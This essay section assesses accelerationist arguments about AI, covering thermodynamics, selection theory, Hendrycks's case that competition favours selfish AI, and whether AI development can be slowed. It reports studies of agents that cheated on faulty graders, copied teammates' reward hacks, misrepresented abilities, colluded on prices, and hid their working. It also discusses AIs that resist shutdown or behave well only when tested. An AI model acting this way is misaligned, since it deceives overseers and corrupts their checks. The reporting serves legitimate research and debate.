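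*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is the most detailed physical criticism of the e/acc reading. It finds no error in England's derivation but questions whether the theory can predict anything on a large scale. The theory applies to systems that exchange heat with their surroundings and receive energy from an outside source, such as a dish of chemicals on a shaking table or the Earth under sunlight. It does not apply to the universe as a whole, which has no known outside source of energy.

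The Earth would also turn sunlight into heat without life. The essay compares a tree with the dark soil beneath it, which would absorb much the same light and warm up directly. Mercury, which is smaller but nearer the Sun, receives roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth and has no life. The chemistry that makes the two planets different is all in the equation's other terms, which cover internal energy and how easily each state can be reached. Nobody can calculate those terms for a whole planet without working out the chemistry separately.

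People use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, roughly one six-thousandth of the 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight that the Earth absorbs. If dissipation alone determined which futures are likely, a slight darkening of the Earth's surface would matter more than all human energy use, because the planet would absorb more sunlight.

Black holes hold far more entropy than all the stars and living things in the observable universe, and when two of them merge the total rises enormously. The essay describes a hypothetical civilisation that uses all the energy of the Milky Way and diverts one small black hole to stop it from merging with another near an inhabited system. Preventing that merger would avoid more entropy than the civilisation could produce in billions of years. If the universe's goal were to produce entropy, civilisations would contribute little to it, and dropping them into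 black holes would contribute more.

One reader replied that the essay had chosen its examples badly. Even if life makes little difference to how much energy a planet dissipates, the balance may favour organised structure in some smaller systems. This is a reasonable defence of England, whose theory is about such systems. It helps Verdon less, because his conclusion is about the whole future of the universe.

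This physics does not determine how soon AI should arrive. Entropy would keep rising during a pause in AI development, as it did before computers existed.

### Tests of the hypothesis

Some experiments fit dissipative adaptation. England describes one in which researchers put 40 metal beads in oil under a high voltage. From a random starting arrangement, the beads tended to gather into branching chains that carried more current and dissipated energy faster. In another, silver nanoparticles under a laser formed clumps whose optical response had shifted towards the laser's wavelength. England sees the second result as only tentative support.

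England's group has also looked for the effect in simulations. In one from 2017, jostling particles could form and break bonds while a regular force shook some of them. The bonded structures came to resonate with the shaking, and the extra energy they absorbed helped to stabilise them. A second simulation that year used random networks of chemical reactions, in which only rare combinations of concentrations could draw strongly on an outside source of energy. Over long runs, the networks reached these combinations more often than expected by chance. Both simulations are good evidence that the mechanism can work. But the modellers chose the rules and the source of energy, so the results do not show how common the effect is in nature, and neither simulation contained anything like an organism.

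Quantum models have given mixed results. In *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021), the most adapted state of a simple system was indeed the one that had absorbed and then dissipated the most energy. *Emergence of energy-avoiding and energy-seeking behaviours in nonequilibrium dissipative quantum systems* (2022) reports that driven systems can also come to avoid energy.

Verdon's argument also requires that more dissipation make living machinery work better, at least roughly. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, tested this idea in three models. The first was of kinesin, a protein fueled by ATP that carries cargo through cells. As they raised the ATP concentration from 1 to 10 millimolar, dissipation kept increasing, but the motor's efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimolar and then fell. The second model, of a biological clock,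 kept time most regularly at an intermediate rate of dissipation. In the third, of how cells adjust to a stimulus, accuracy had no general relation to dissipation.

These models cover only parts of cells, but they are evidence against treating energy use as a measure of success. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019), a review of the field, likewise predicts that natural selection will favour machines that use dissipation effectively or avoid it. The models don't refute England, who never said that more dissipation always improves performance.

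Physicists have not settled how widely dissipative adaptation applies. The 2022 review *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* calls the concept "still somewhat controversial", and *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) still treats it as a hypothesis. Verdon, however, presents it as the established explanation for the origin of life.

### Whether a statistical tendency is enough

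An accelerationist can give up most of this physics and keep the more modest claim, also made in the *Notes*, that higher forms of intelligence are "statistically favored". That claim requires only that societies that capture more energy tend to outlast or absorb their competitors, not that the universe maximises entropy by law.

The claim has a respectable precedent in ecology, Howard Odum's maximum power principle. *The thermodynamic efficiency of coupled chaotic dissipative structures* (2026) explains this as the idea that selection should favour systems that increase their overall flow of energy. History also lends the claim some support, since farming societies displaced many foragers, and countries that burned coal conquered many that did not. So a tendency towards greater energy use may well exist, but competition would explain it, and thermodynamics would only determine how much energy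 competing requires.

To show that capturing more energy helps civilisations last, someone would have to measure how much energy many societies captured and test whether this predicted which ones lasted. The measurement has to come before the outcome, since historians can always find some respect in which the winners used energy well. The test also has to separate energy from other advantages. European conquerors in the Americas had guns and ships, but they also carried smallpox. There are also few independent cases, because industrial societies borrowed technology from one another and now form something close to a single world economy, which has no rivals.

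A society that captures energy quickly may also exhaust its soil or destroy itself with its weapons, and a study of only the surviving societies would leave out these failures. The problem is worse for advanced AI, because no civilisation is known to have built a superintelligence, so there is no record of how long such civilisations last.

Even if a tendency towards greater energy use were well established, it would not settle most of the dispute over AI. A civilisation with solar farms across the solar system would capture a great deal of energy whether people had kept control of their machines or the machines had eliminated the people. The tendency does not favour either outcome, and if it operates over centuries, it is compatible with a ten-year delay in AI development.

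## Competition and selection among AI systems

Competition is the other force the evolutionary argument relies on, and it does not depend on contested physics. Accelerationists can argue that if firms, states and AI systems compete and the better ones spread, people will find good uses for AI without anyone steering the process. Critics accept much of this description but expect competition to spread AI systems that are bad for people.

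### The case for leaving AI to competition

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* claims that varied markets discover useful things better than central control does. Nobody knows in advance which uses of a new technology will be valuable. Many firms can try different uses at once, and money then moves towards whatever works, whereas a planner has to choose before seeing the results.

Planners also lack information, a point best known from the economist Friedrich Hayek. He argued in 1945 that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, and that prices let them adjust to one another without anyone collecting it. Verdon adds that information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top damages everything below. He argues that even a state that could observe everything could only use models simple enough for officials to understand.

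Officials often reduce variety because a uniform society is easier to manage. Verdon thinks this makes the society brittle, because it has few alternatives to fall back on when conditions change, and that a more adaptable rival will eventually outperform it.

The history of AI gives this argument some support. For much of the 1990s and 2000s, most researchers thought neural networks were unpromising. A few groups kept working on them, and nearly every leading AI system now uses them. If a single agency had controlled funding and supported only what most experts favoured, that work might have ended.

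Richard Sutton extends the argument to AI systems themselves. He recommends "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit, in place of "centralized control based on fear/safety". Trade is an example, since a baker and a customer don't need to want the same things. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports a speech in which he counted open letters calling for a pause, attempts to align AI with people's goals, and limits on its computing power as calls for central control. He compared them to tariffs, economic sanctions and restrictions on speech.

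Sutton admitted in the same speech that humans often "suck" at cooperation. He also expects power to flow to the most intelligent agents, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). People can usually rely on trade when they have something to offer or a court to appeal to. But if AIs could do everything more cheaply than people and held most of the power, Sutton would need another reason to expect them to keep cooperating.

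The argument for variety supports having many developers more than it supports rejecting common rules. Aircraft makers compete even though regulators must approve every new design. Trial and error also works only if people survive the errors, and there may be no second attempt after losing control of a superintelligence. If civilisation is too chaotic for regulators to predict, accelerationists can't predict that unregulated AI will turn out well either.

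In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) object to e/acc's faith in markets even more than to its faith in technology. They argue that competition, profit and speed pull AI developers away from safety, but they mostly assert this effect rather than measure it. They also advocate an economy that does not aim at growth, so they are hostile to e/acc from the start.

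### Fisher's theorem

Verdon bases his preference for variety on the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Fitness here means the expected rate at which a type leaves copies, which has nothing to do with moral worth. According to the theorem, the part of the change in mean fitness that is due to selection equals the genetic variance in fitness. When generations are separate, one also divides by the mean:

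change in mean fitness due to selection = variance in fitness / mean fitness

Verdon is right that selection needs variety. Suppose half of a population leaves one copy each and the other half leaves three. Mean fitness is 2 and the variance is 1, so selection should raise the mean by 0.5. In the next generation, the second type outnumbers the first by three to one, and the mean is 2.5. If every member had left two copies, the mean would have stayed at 2.

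But Fisher's theorem covers only part of the change in mean fitness. Harris's *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) shows that mean fitness is certain to rise only if each type has a fixed fitness and offspring are the same type as their parents. In living things, most mutations are harmful and can cancel out the gains from selection. AIs that design their successors would be even further from these conditions, because a new system might have little in common with its designer. In Harris's simplest example, each program designs a single successor less fit than itself, and fitness falls towards zero. Harris proves that fitness will reach the highest attainable level if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself.

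A different problem arises when fitness depends on what others do. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Two AI companies might face the same problem if both would be better off testing their products thoroughly than if neither did, but each gains by skipping the tests while the other does them.

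Let p be the share of cooperators in a large population whose members meet at random, and suppose that points determine how many copies each player leaves. On average, a cooperator gets 3p points and a defector gets 1 + 4p. Defectors always score more, so they spread. The population's average score is 1 + 3p − p², which falls steadily from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when everyone defects.

Fisher's theorem remains true throughout this decline. When half the players cooperate, cooperators average 1.5 points and defectors average 3, for an overall mean of 2.25. The variance is 0.5625, and dividing it by the mean gives the 0.25 points that selection adds. The next generation is one-third cooperators, and it would average 2.5 if each type still earned what it did before. But both types earn less with fewer cooperators to play against, so the actual average is about 1.89. The theorem covers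 only the gain from the changed mix of players, which is smaller than the loss from lower payoffs.

An accelerationist can reply that real firms deal with each other repeatedly, sign contracts, and lose customers when they cheat. These conditions make cooperation more profitable, and many markets work well because of them. But contracts need courts, and cheating damages a firm's reputation only if someone discovers it, so the reply depends on institutions as well as competition.

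### Hendrycks's argument that selection favours selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, sees competition much as Verdon does but reaches the opposite conclusion. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Hendrycks says that companies and armed forces do the selecting when they choose which AIs to use, but that their rivals limit their choices, because firms that refuse to give AIs more autonomy fall behind. For example, a company whose AI has written good advertisements for a year may stop checking its work, then give it a vaguer goal, and later a bank account and the power to hire people.

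States face the same pressure in a harsher form. Hendrycks imagines commanders who estimate a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons, but are certain to lose the war if they hold back while the enemy does not. They may take the risk even though nobody wants the result. In *Frontier Red Team*, Anthropic similarly predicts that some civilian institutions will come to consist only of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) where agents outcompete people on speed or cost.

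Being useful helps an AI to spread, but so does merely seeming useful. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", and it will sometimes make more money. An AI that is hard to switch off, perhaps because a business depends on it, will outlast one that is easy to switch off. An AI that gains influence and resources can also do more for its owner, so owners may end up favouring systems that seek power. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, but he means only that they help an AI to spread at others' expense. An AI can have them without intending anything, just as a cuckoo can lay its eggs in other birds' nests without understanding why.

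Cooperation evolves in nature, but Hendrycks doubts that it would protect people from AIs. Animals help partners who can return the favour, but humans would have little to offer much more capable AIs. Animals also help their relatives, and AIs would be more closely related to one another than to humans. Groups whose members cooperate can outcompete other groups, but only if each member contributes something. All three mechanisms could lead AIs to cooperate with each other and leave people out.

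How quickly this would happen depends on the numbers. Suppose one variant grows by 10% a round and another by 5%, and the faster one starts with 1% of the population. The ratio between them begins at 1 to 99 and increases by a factor of 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048, each round. The faster variant reaches half the population when

1.048ⁿ ≈ 99, which gives n = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.05) ≈ 99 rounds

The slower variant does not shrink in the meantime. It grows about 125-fold, so its owners might not notice that anything was wrong.

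If the slower variant grew by 5% and the faster one by only 6%, the change would take about 485 rounds. With the original growth rates but the faster variant starting at one in a million, it would take about 297. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds that selection can take many human generations when the favoured type starts out rare or has only a small advantage, depending on how many AI generations pass in one human generation. Ninety-nine rounds would take almost a century if a round were a year, but about three months if it were a day. The paper also warns that the alignment people observe early on may differ considerably from what selection eventually sustains.

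Hendrycks describes his scenario as speculative. The weakest step in his argument is the claim that selfish traits would give AI systems an advantage, because that depends on what buyers and governments notice and punish. He proposes safeguards that would reduce this advantage, such as aviation-style regulation, tools for inspecting the inner workings of AI systems, and groups of AIs that act together to restrain any AI that seeks too much power.

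### Hendrycks's reply to people who welcome succession

Hendrycks also addresses Larry Page, Sutton and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has said that humans will not remain "the crown of creation" and that this is fine. Hendrycks thinks they confuse evolution with progress. Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar that makes many of them ill, and a tendency to distrust strangers. People don't have to approve of these traits just because selection produced them.

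His more original point is that unrestrained evolution would be bad for the AIs too. Competing animals put much of their energy into claws, armour and poison, which often leave neither side better off. AIs might end up in similar arms races, and might suffer in them if they can suffer. A population in which everyone is generous is also unstable, because a few selfish members can exploit the rest and multiply.

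Hendrycks expects the process to go further if AIs can edit their own values. An AI that cares about beauty or friendship spends resources on them that an AI that cares only about spreading would save. Over time, competition could remove every value except reproduction. People who want machines to inherit the future because machines would be wiser or happier than humans therefore have a reason to restrain the competition that produces them. This argument does not apply to people who value growth for its own sake, as Land does.

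Hendrycks argues that a civilisation would lose at most a few galaxies a year by starting more slowly, and that this loss is negligible compared with the risk of ruining the whole future through haste.

### Experiments with competing and cooperating agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested what selection does to AI agents. In each run, 20 agents answered one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Every agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 per answer. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with one whose prompt was an altered copy of a successful agent's.

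In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) that they wrote. In a neutral group, the researchers removed agents at random. They ran each version ten times, with these average results:

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
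| Charge for each token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The charge for tokens favoured agents that did not show their working, and these agents usually got the sum wrong. Some of their prompts came to include instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". Nobody had told the agents about the payments, so they could not have planned this.

Both sides can find support in these results. Selection raised accuracy when mistakes were penalized, as defenders of markets would expect, but ruined it when only something else was penalized. Real customers would stop paying for wrong sums, so the second result is most relevant to work that buyers can't easily check. The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and the agents never interacted.

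Research on cooperation among AI agents has had mixed results. In a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, which Pilgrim and colleagues summarise, agents repeatedly decided whether to give resources to others. The better-performing half survived each of ten generations and passed advice to new agents. Cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and declined with GPT-4o. The experiment could not distinguish the effects of selection from those of any tendency the models had to rewrite strategies in a particular direction. Pilgrim and colleagues also review studies in which agents bidding for contracts learned to misrepresent their abilities and agents in a simulated market colluded on prices.

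Bad behaviour can also spread by imitation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models, with designs and predictions registered in advance. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Its instructions were not to rig the code to pass, and to report the task if it could not complete it.

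When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw one in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. In the networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across all the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

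These results count against the expectation that a group of agents will correct itself, though some are more encouraging. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the networks down to 12%. In a separate experiment with smaller teams, warnings worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unmarked, compared with 82% if the record marked it as accepted. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain this, but notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

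Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. No agent left more copies of itself by cheating, so the cheating did not spread by natural selection. The study supports Hendrycks's view that harmful behaviour can spread among AIs without anyone wanting it to, but not his claim that competition produces selfish models.

In a Google DeepMind study, AI agents found a way to cheat that nobody had planted. Import AI (2026) quotes the researchers' account of 100 agents working together on 71 open problems. After the group had correctly solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the trick had spread through a shared library and the group had "solved" the other 34. Some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure. According to tbreak, about 24% objected by checking the false proofs, warning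 others or filing complaints, but they had no way to enforce the rules. This was a sort of decentralised cooperation, and it failed because no authority could throw out the false results.

### Breeding and wild selection

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses two meanings of natural selection. He relies on Lewontin's broad definition to show that AI is subject to selection, but his prediction that AI will be selfish requires blind selection, in which nobody chooses which systems survive. If developers breed AI as people breed dogs, they can discard systems that show signs of deceit.

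Hendrycks had anticipated this objection. He answers that people under competitive pressure select whatever keeps them competitive, which is often not what they would choose freely. They can also select only on what they see, so an AI that behaves well during tests and badly afterwards would pass. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI must already be selfish, which is what Hendrycks is trying to explain. For natural selection to be the cause, deceit would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and breeding it out.

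This is a fair objection to the idea that selection would create an AI that secretly schemes, but deception can start in a simpler way. Harris shows that if an AI gains resources both by being capable and by misleading the people who judge it, selection increases both traits, even though humans allocate the resources. Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective tests. That would help only if the tests were sound, since Vaid's agents cheated on an automatic test that was wrong.

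*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) replies that people select AI for being useful to them, so the likely result is a flatterer that confirms its users' mistaken beliefs, not a tyrant. Hendrycks also expects flattery, so the disagreement is over whether AIs will seek power as well.

Boudry and Friederich's best evidence that competition need not make a dangerous technology more dangerous is that flying and nuclear power both became much safer while companies competed to sell them. They credit much of this improvement to regulation and liability law, along with customers' fear of accidents. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, for example, led to expensive settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. They also concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and even its makers do not fully understand it. Their examples therefore count against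 Hendrycks's pessimism but do not support Verdon, who wants less regulation.

They also warn that a domesticated AI need not be safe, since an army could breed AIs to kill. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs that copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power would be a grave danger. In Quillette, Boudry explains that such a population would be hard to remove because the copies best at evading destruction would multiply. He notes that after centuries of effort, humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

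Boudry and Friederich doubt that blind selection would last even then, because superintelligent AIs would probably plan their own development. Planning is not necessarily safer. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares natural selection with improvement that AIs direct themselves. Such AIs may more quickly reach whatever their goals favour, but if people have specified those goals badly, the extra speed does not correct the mistake.

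## Whether the development of AI could be slowed or steered

Many accelerationists think AI is inevitable because competition leaves nobody able to stop it, whatever they think of the results. Richard Sutton and the founders of the company Mechanize have each argued this at length. But "inevitable" can mean several things, and their arguments support some versions of the claim much better than others.

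### Sutton's four steps

In the interview with Patel, Sutton argues for the inevitability of AI succession in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

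He concludes that power will pass either to AI or to "augmented humans", people whose abilities AI has increased. He thinks the results could be good or bad.

The world has no unified authority, but the argument needs the stronger claim that only such an authority could hold researchers back. Countries without a common government sometimes give up a technology together, as they did with ozone-destroying chemicals. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz similarly refuses to accept that humans will always be unable to coordinate.

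Sutton may not need the second step, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, because developers have already built very capable systems that they understand poorly. The third step, that researchers won't stop at human-level AI, is plausible because human ability is not a natural stopping point for a machine. AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, and its successor AlphaZero, which learned without human games, then beat AlphaGo. But a ban on superintelligence would aim to make researchers stop, so someone arguing that bans must fail can't assume that they won't.

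The fourth step fits the relation between humans and other animals, but less so relations among humans, since the most powerful people are rarely the most intelligent. Power also depends on laws, money and armies, and a very intelligent AI might increase its owner's power instead of its own.

Sutton also tells Patel that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that change is inevitable, because a change is voluntary only if people can refuse it.

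### Mechanize's fixed order of discovery

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compare humanity to a stream that runs down into a valley and reaches the bottom despite any barriers people put in its way. They expect "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses.

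Barnett and colleagues start from the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before people could grind lenses. Once the prerequisites exist, they argue, someone soon makes the invention, and competition forces others to adopt it if it is useful enough. They also argue that machines that replace workers are more useful than machines that help them. A robotic arm that helps someone tidy a room still needs a person there, whereas a thousand autonomous robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They conclude that full automation will come, and that people can only choose whether to hasten it.

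The main evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The essay also cites isolated societies that developed similar technologies. The Aztecs, for example, had irrigation, street grids, currency and professional armies before they met the Spanish.

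Lists of simultaneous discoveries don't show how common independent discovery is. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure it and estimates a rate of about 2–3% for academic papers. If someone else has that chance each year of publishing an abandoned idea, then 54% to 67% of abandoned ideas would still be unpublished after 20 years (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰).

Important ideas attract more people. If a discovery had a 10% chance of being made each year, a figure Clancy uses only as an illustration, the chance that nobody made it in 20 years would be 12%. Brian Potter examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 for *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* In 105 cases, more than one person had described a workable version or tried to build one, and in 72, more than one had succeeded or come close. Potter chose inventions that had changed history, and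 superintelligence would surely be one. A single laboratory probably couldn't prevent it by refusing to build it.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable, but very little evidence about whether a rule binding every laboratory would work. If Bell had died in 1875, Gray could have invented the telephone in his place, but we can't infer from that whether a law against telephones would have worked.

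### Four meanings of "inevitable"

Sutton and Mechanize could be claiming any of four things about superintelligence, and their premises do not support all of them:

| Claim | Support from Sutton | Support from Mechanize |
|---|---|---|
| Some superintelligence arrives eventually | Steps 2 and 3, provided that step 1 rules out a lasting ban | Simultaneous invention and competition |
| It arrives at a fixed time | None | Weak: invention soon follows its prerequisites, but barriers can delay it |
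| It takes a fixed form | None: successors may be AIs or augmented humans | Some: societies converge, and full automation outcompetes assistance |
| Humans lose power to it | Step 4 | Indirect: people who do no necessary work may have less influence |

The claim about timing matters most to anyone deciding whether to slow AI, and it has the least support. Mechanize concedes that people can delay a technology, and its essay ends by inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which would be impossible if the date were fixed. Clancy takes a more moderate view in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, arguing that the major kinds of technology probably arrive sooner or later, but that people can greatly affect their timing, sequence and details.

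Those details can matter a great deal. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, largely agrees that technology shapes societies, but points out that Britain's colonies reached independence by very different routes. Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, while the end of British rule in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. A historian might call independence inevitable in all three cases and still think the route mattered. Keller also worries about the people who would die if progress were slow, and so does not simply oppose speed.

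*Human Agency at Stake* defends Mechanize's view that automation will come, but argues that people can still decide who owns the machines and who benefits. On that view, two societies could have the same technology and distribute power in opposite ways. Mechanize's evidence concerns which technologies appear, so it cannot show who will control them.

### Drago's and Kulveit's replies

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, compares Mechanize's view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who is saved and who is damned. He lists societies that did not use what they had discovered. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not build carts. The ancient Greeks built a geared machine for tracking the heavens, and nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century. These examples count against the idea that technologies arrive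 in a fixed order and on a fixed timetable. They are weaker evidence against the idea that technologies arrive eventually, because carts did reach Mexico and people did build complex clockwork again.

Drago's better example is renewable energy. Governments and investors supported solar and wind power for years before either could compete with fossil fuels. Both are now competitive on cost, and getting there didn't require banning coal first. Drago wants to do the same for AI by investing early in systems that help people work rather than replace them. He suggests assistants that serve a single user, and powerful tools for narrow scientific problems.

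He admits he cannot guarantee success. His plan depends on assistants staying competitive with full automation for some time, and he wrote in 2025, when AI agents were still clumsy. Renewables had decades to get cheaper, but assistants may have less time than he hoped, since Claude is doing a growing share of Anthropic's research.

Jan Kulveit, a researcher on AI risk, objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that Mechanize treats humanity's inability to act together as permanent. He accepts that humanity coordinates poorly now, but thinks it is moving towards more deliberate action on a large scale. A civilisation that could form and carry out intentions could choose among technologies. He describes a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who make human labour worthless. His objection is a fair reply to a claim about what humanity can ever do, but it doesn't show that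 coordination will improve in time.

Kulveit also quotes a comment that Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the essay, had made about two years earlier. Barnett imagined AIs gradually taking over the economy until people lost power, but suggested that people might use AI to foresee this and find ways to prevent it. Barnett replied to Kulveit that his objection had always been to violent takeovers, and that a peaceful, lawful transfer of power would probably be good or at least neutral. He added that a pause would not meaningfully reduce the risk of violence, while faster AI could save billions of lives. He would not need these arguments against slowing AI if a pause were impossible.

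### Technologies that people have restrained

Scottish researchers announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned human reproductive cloning. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported cloning monkeys by a similar method, yet nobody has produced a verified human clone. Barnett and colleagues accept this as an apparent counterexample, but say that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. One reader of Kulveit's post answered that copies of the greatest scientists would be an immense advantage, and that a delay of one generation would be well worth having for AI.

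Biologists paused some of their own research more briefly in the 1970s. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The US government issued its own guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the fears faded. By 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by modified bacteria. The pause delayed the field by less than a year, and it worked partly because the scientists expected to resume.

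Nuclear power shows how public opposition and cost can hold back a technology without a treaty. Its share of the world's electricity fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9% in the early 2020s. Accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 increased opposition, and stricter safety rules made plants more expensive. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, but China continued to build new ones. Barnett and colleagues reply that countries could give up nuclear power easily because they had coal, gas and other energy sources.

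The record on biological weapons is much worse. The United States renounced them in 1969, and a treaty banning their development and possession took effect in 1975, with no provision for routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet authorities blamed bad meat, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. The treaty probably still helped to discourage other countries from building such weapons openly.

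The phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals is the clearest success. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and countries have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers. The treaty restricted trade with non-members and paid poorer countries to switch. When atmospheric measurements showed in 2018 that someone was still making a banned CFC, scientists traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

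| Technology | Cost | Actors | Military value | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproductive cloning | Moderate | Many laboratories | Little | Hard to spot an attempt |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Low | A small research community | Possible | Hard, but researchers knew each other |
| Nuclear power | Billions of dollars a plant | Governments and utilities | Indirect, through weapons material | Easy to find plants |
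| Biological weapons | Moderate | Mostly states | Uncertain | Hard, because vaccine makers use similar equipment |
| CFCs | Moderate | Relatively few chemical producers | Little | Good, through air samples |
| The most advanced AI | Billions of dollars to develop, little to copy | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese | Potentially very high | Easy to find large data centres, hard to tell what they run |

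Some features of AI make its development easier to restrain. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best ones, using machines from a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML. The data centres that house the chips use as much electricity as a town or city. Governments could therefore limit the largest training runs by watching relatively few companies. In this respect, AI is more like CFCs than biological weapons.

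Other features of AI make it harder to limit. Anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it in hours. Better training methods steadily reduce the computing power needed for a given result, so governments would have to keep tightening any limit on computing power. A data centre that trains a dangerous model may also look just like one that serves ordinary customers. The largest difference is that companies and armed forces already want more capable AI, whereas CFC makers had substitutes to sell and few people wanted clones.

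Barnett and colleagues generalise that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming" economic or military advantages. Drago calls their position unfalsifiable, because they can explain away every successful effort by saying that the technology was not decisive. The rule would be fairer if it depended on what governments believed beforehand. By that test, biological weapons partly support Barnett and colleagues, since Soviet leaders thought the weapons valuable enough to cheat on the ban.

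Mechanize gives nuclear weapons as an example of a decisive technology, yet governments have had some influence over how many exist and what happens to them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and no treaty has abolished them. But dozens of countries that could build them have not, South Africa dismantled its own, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. No country has used one in war since 1945.

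### The race between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments can each argue that if they slow down, the other will win. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) quotes the Speaker of the US House, Mike Johnson, as saying that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Qi also cites Chinese experts who see American calls for a slowdown as another way to contain China.

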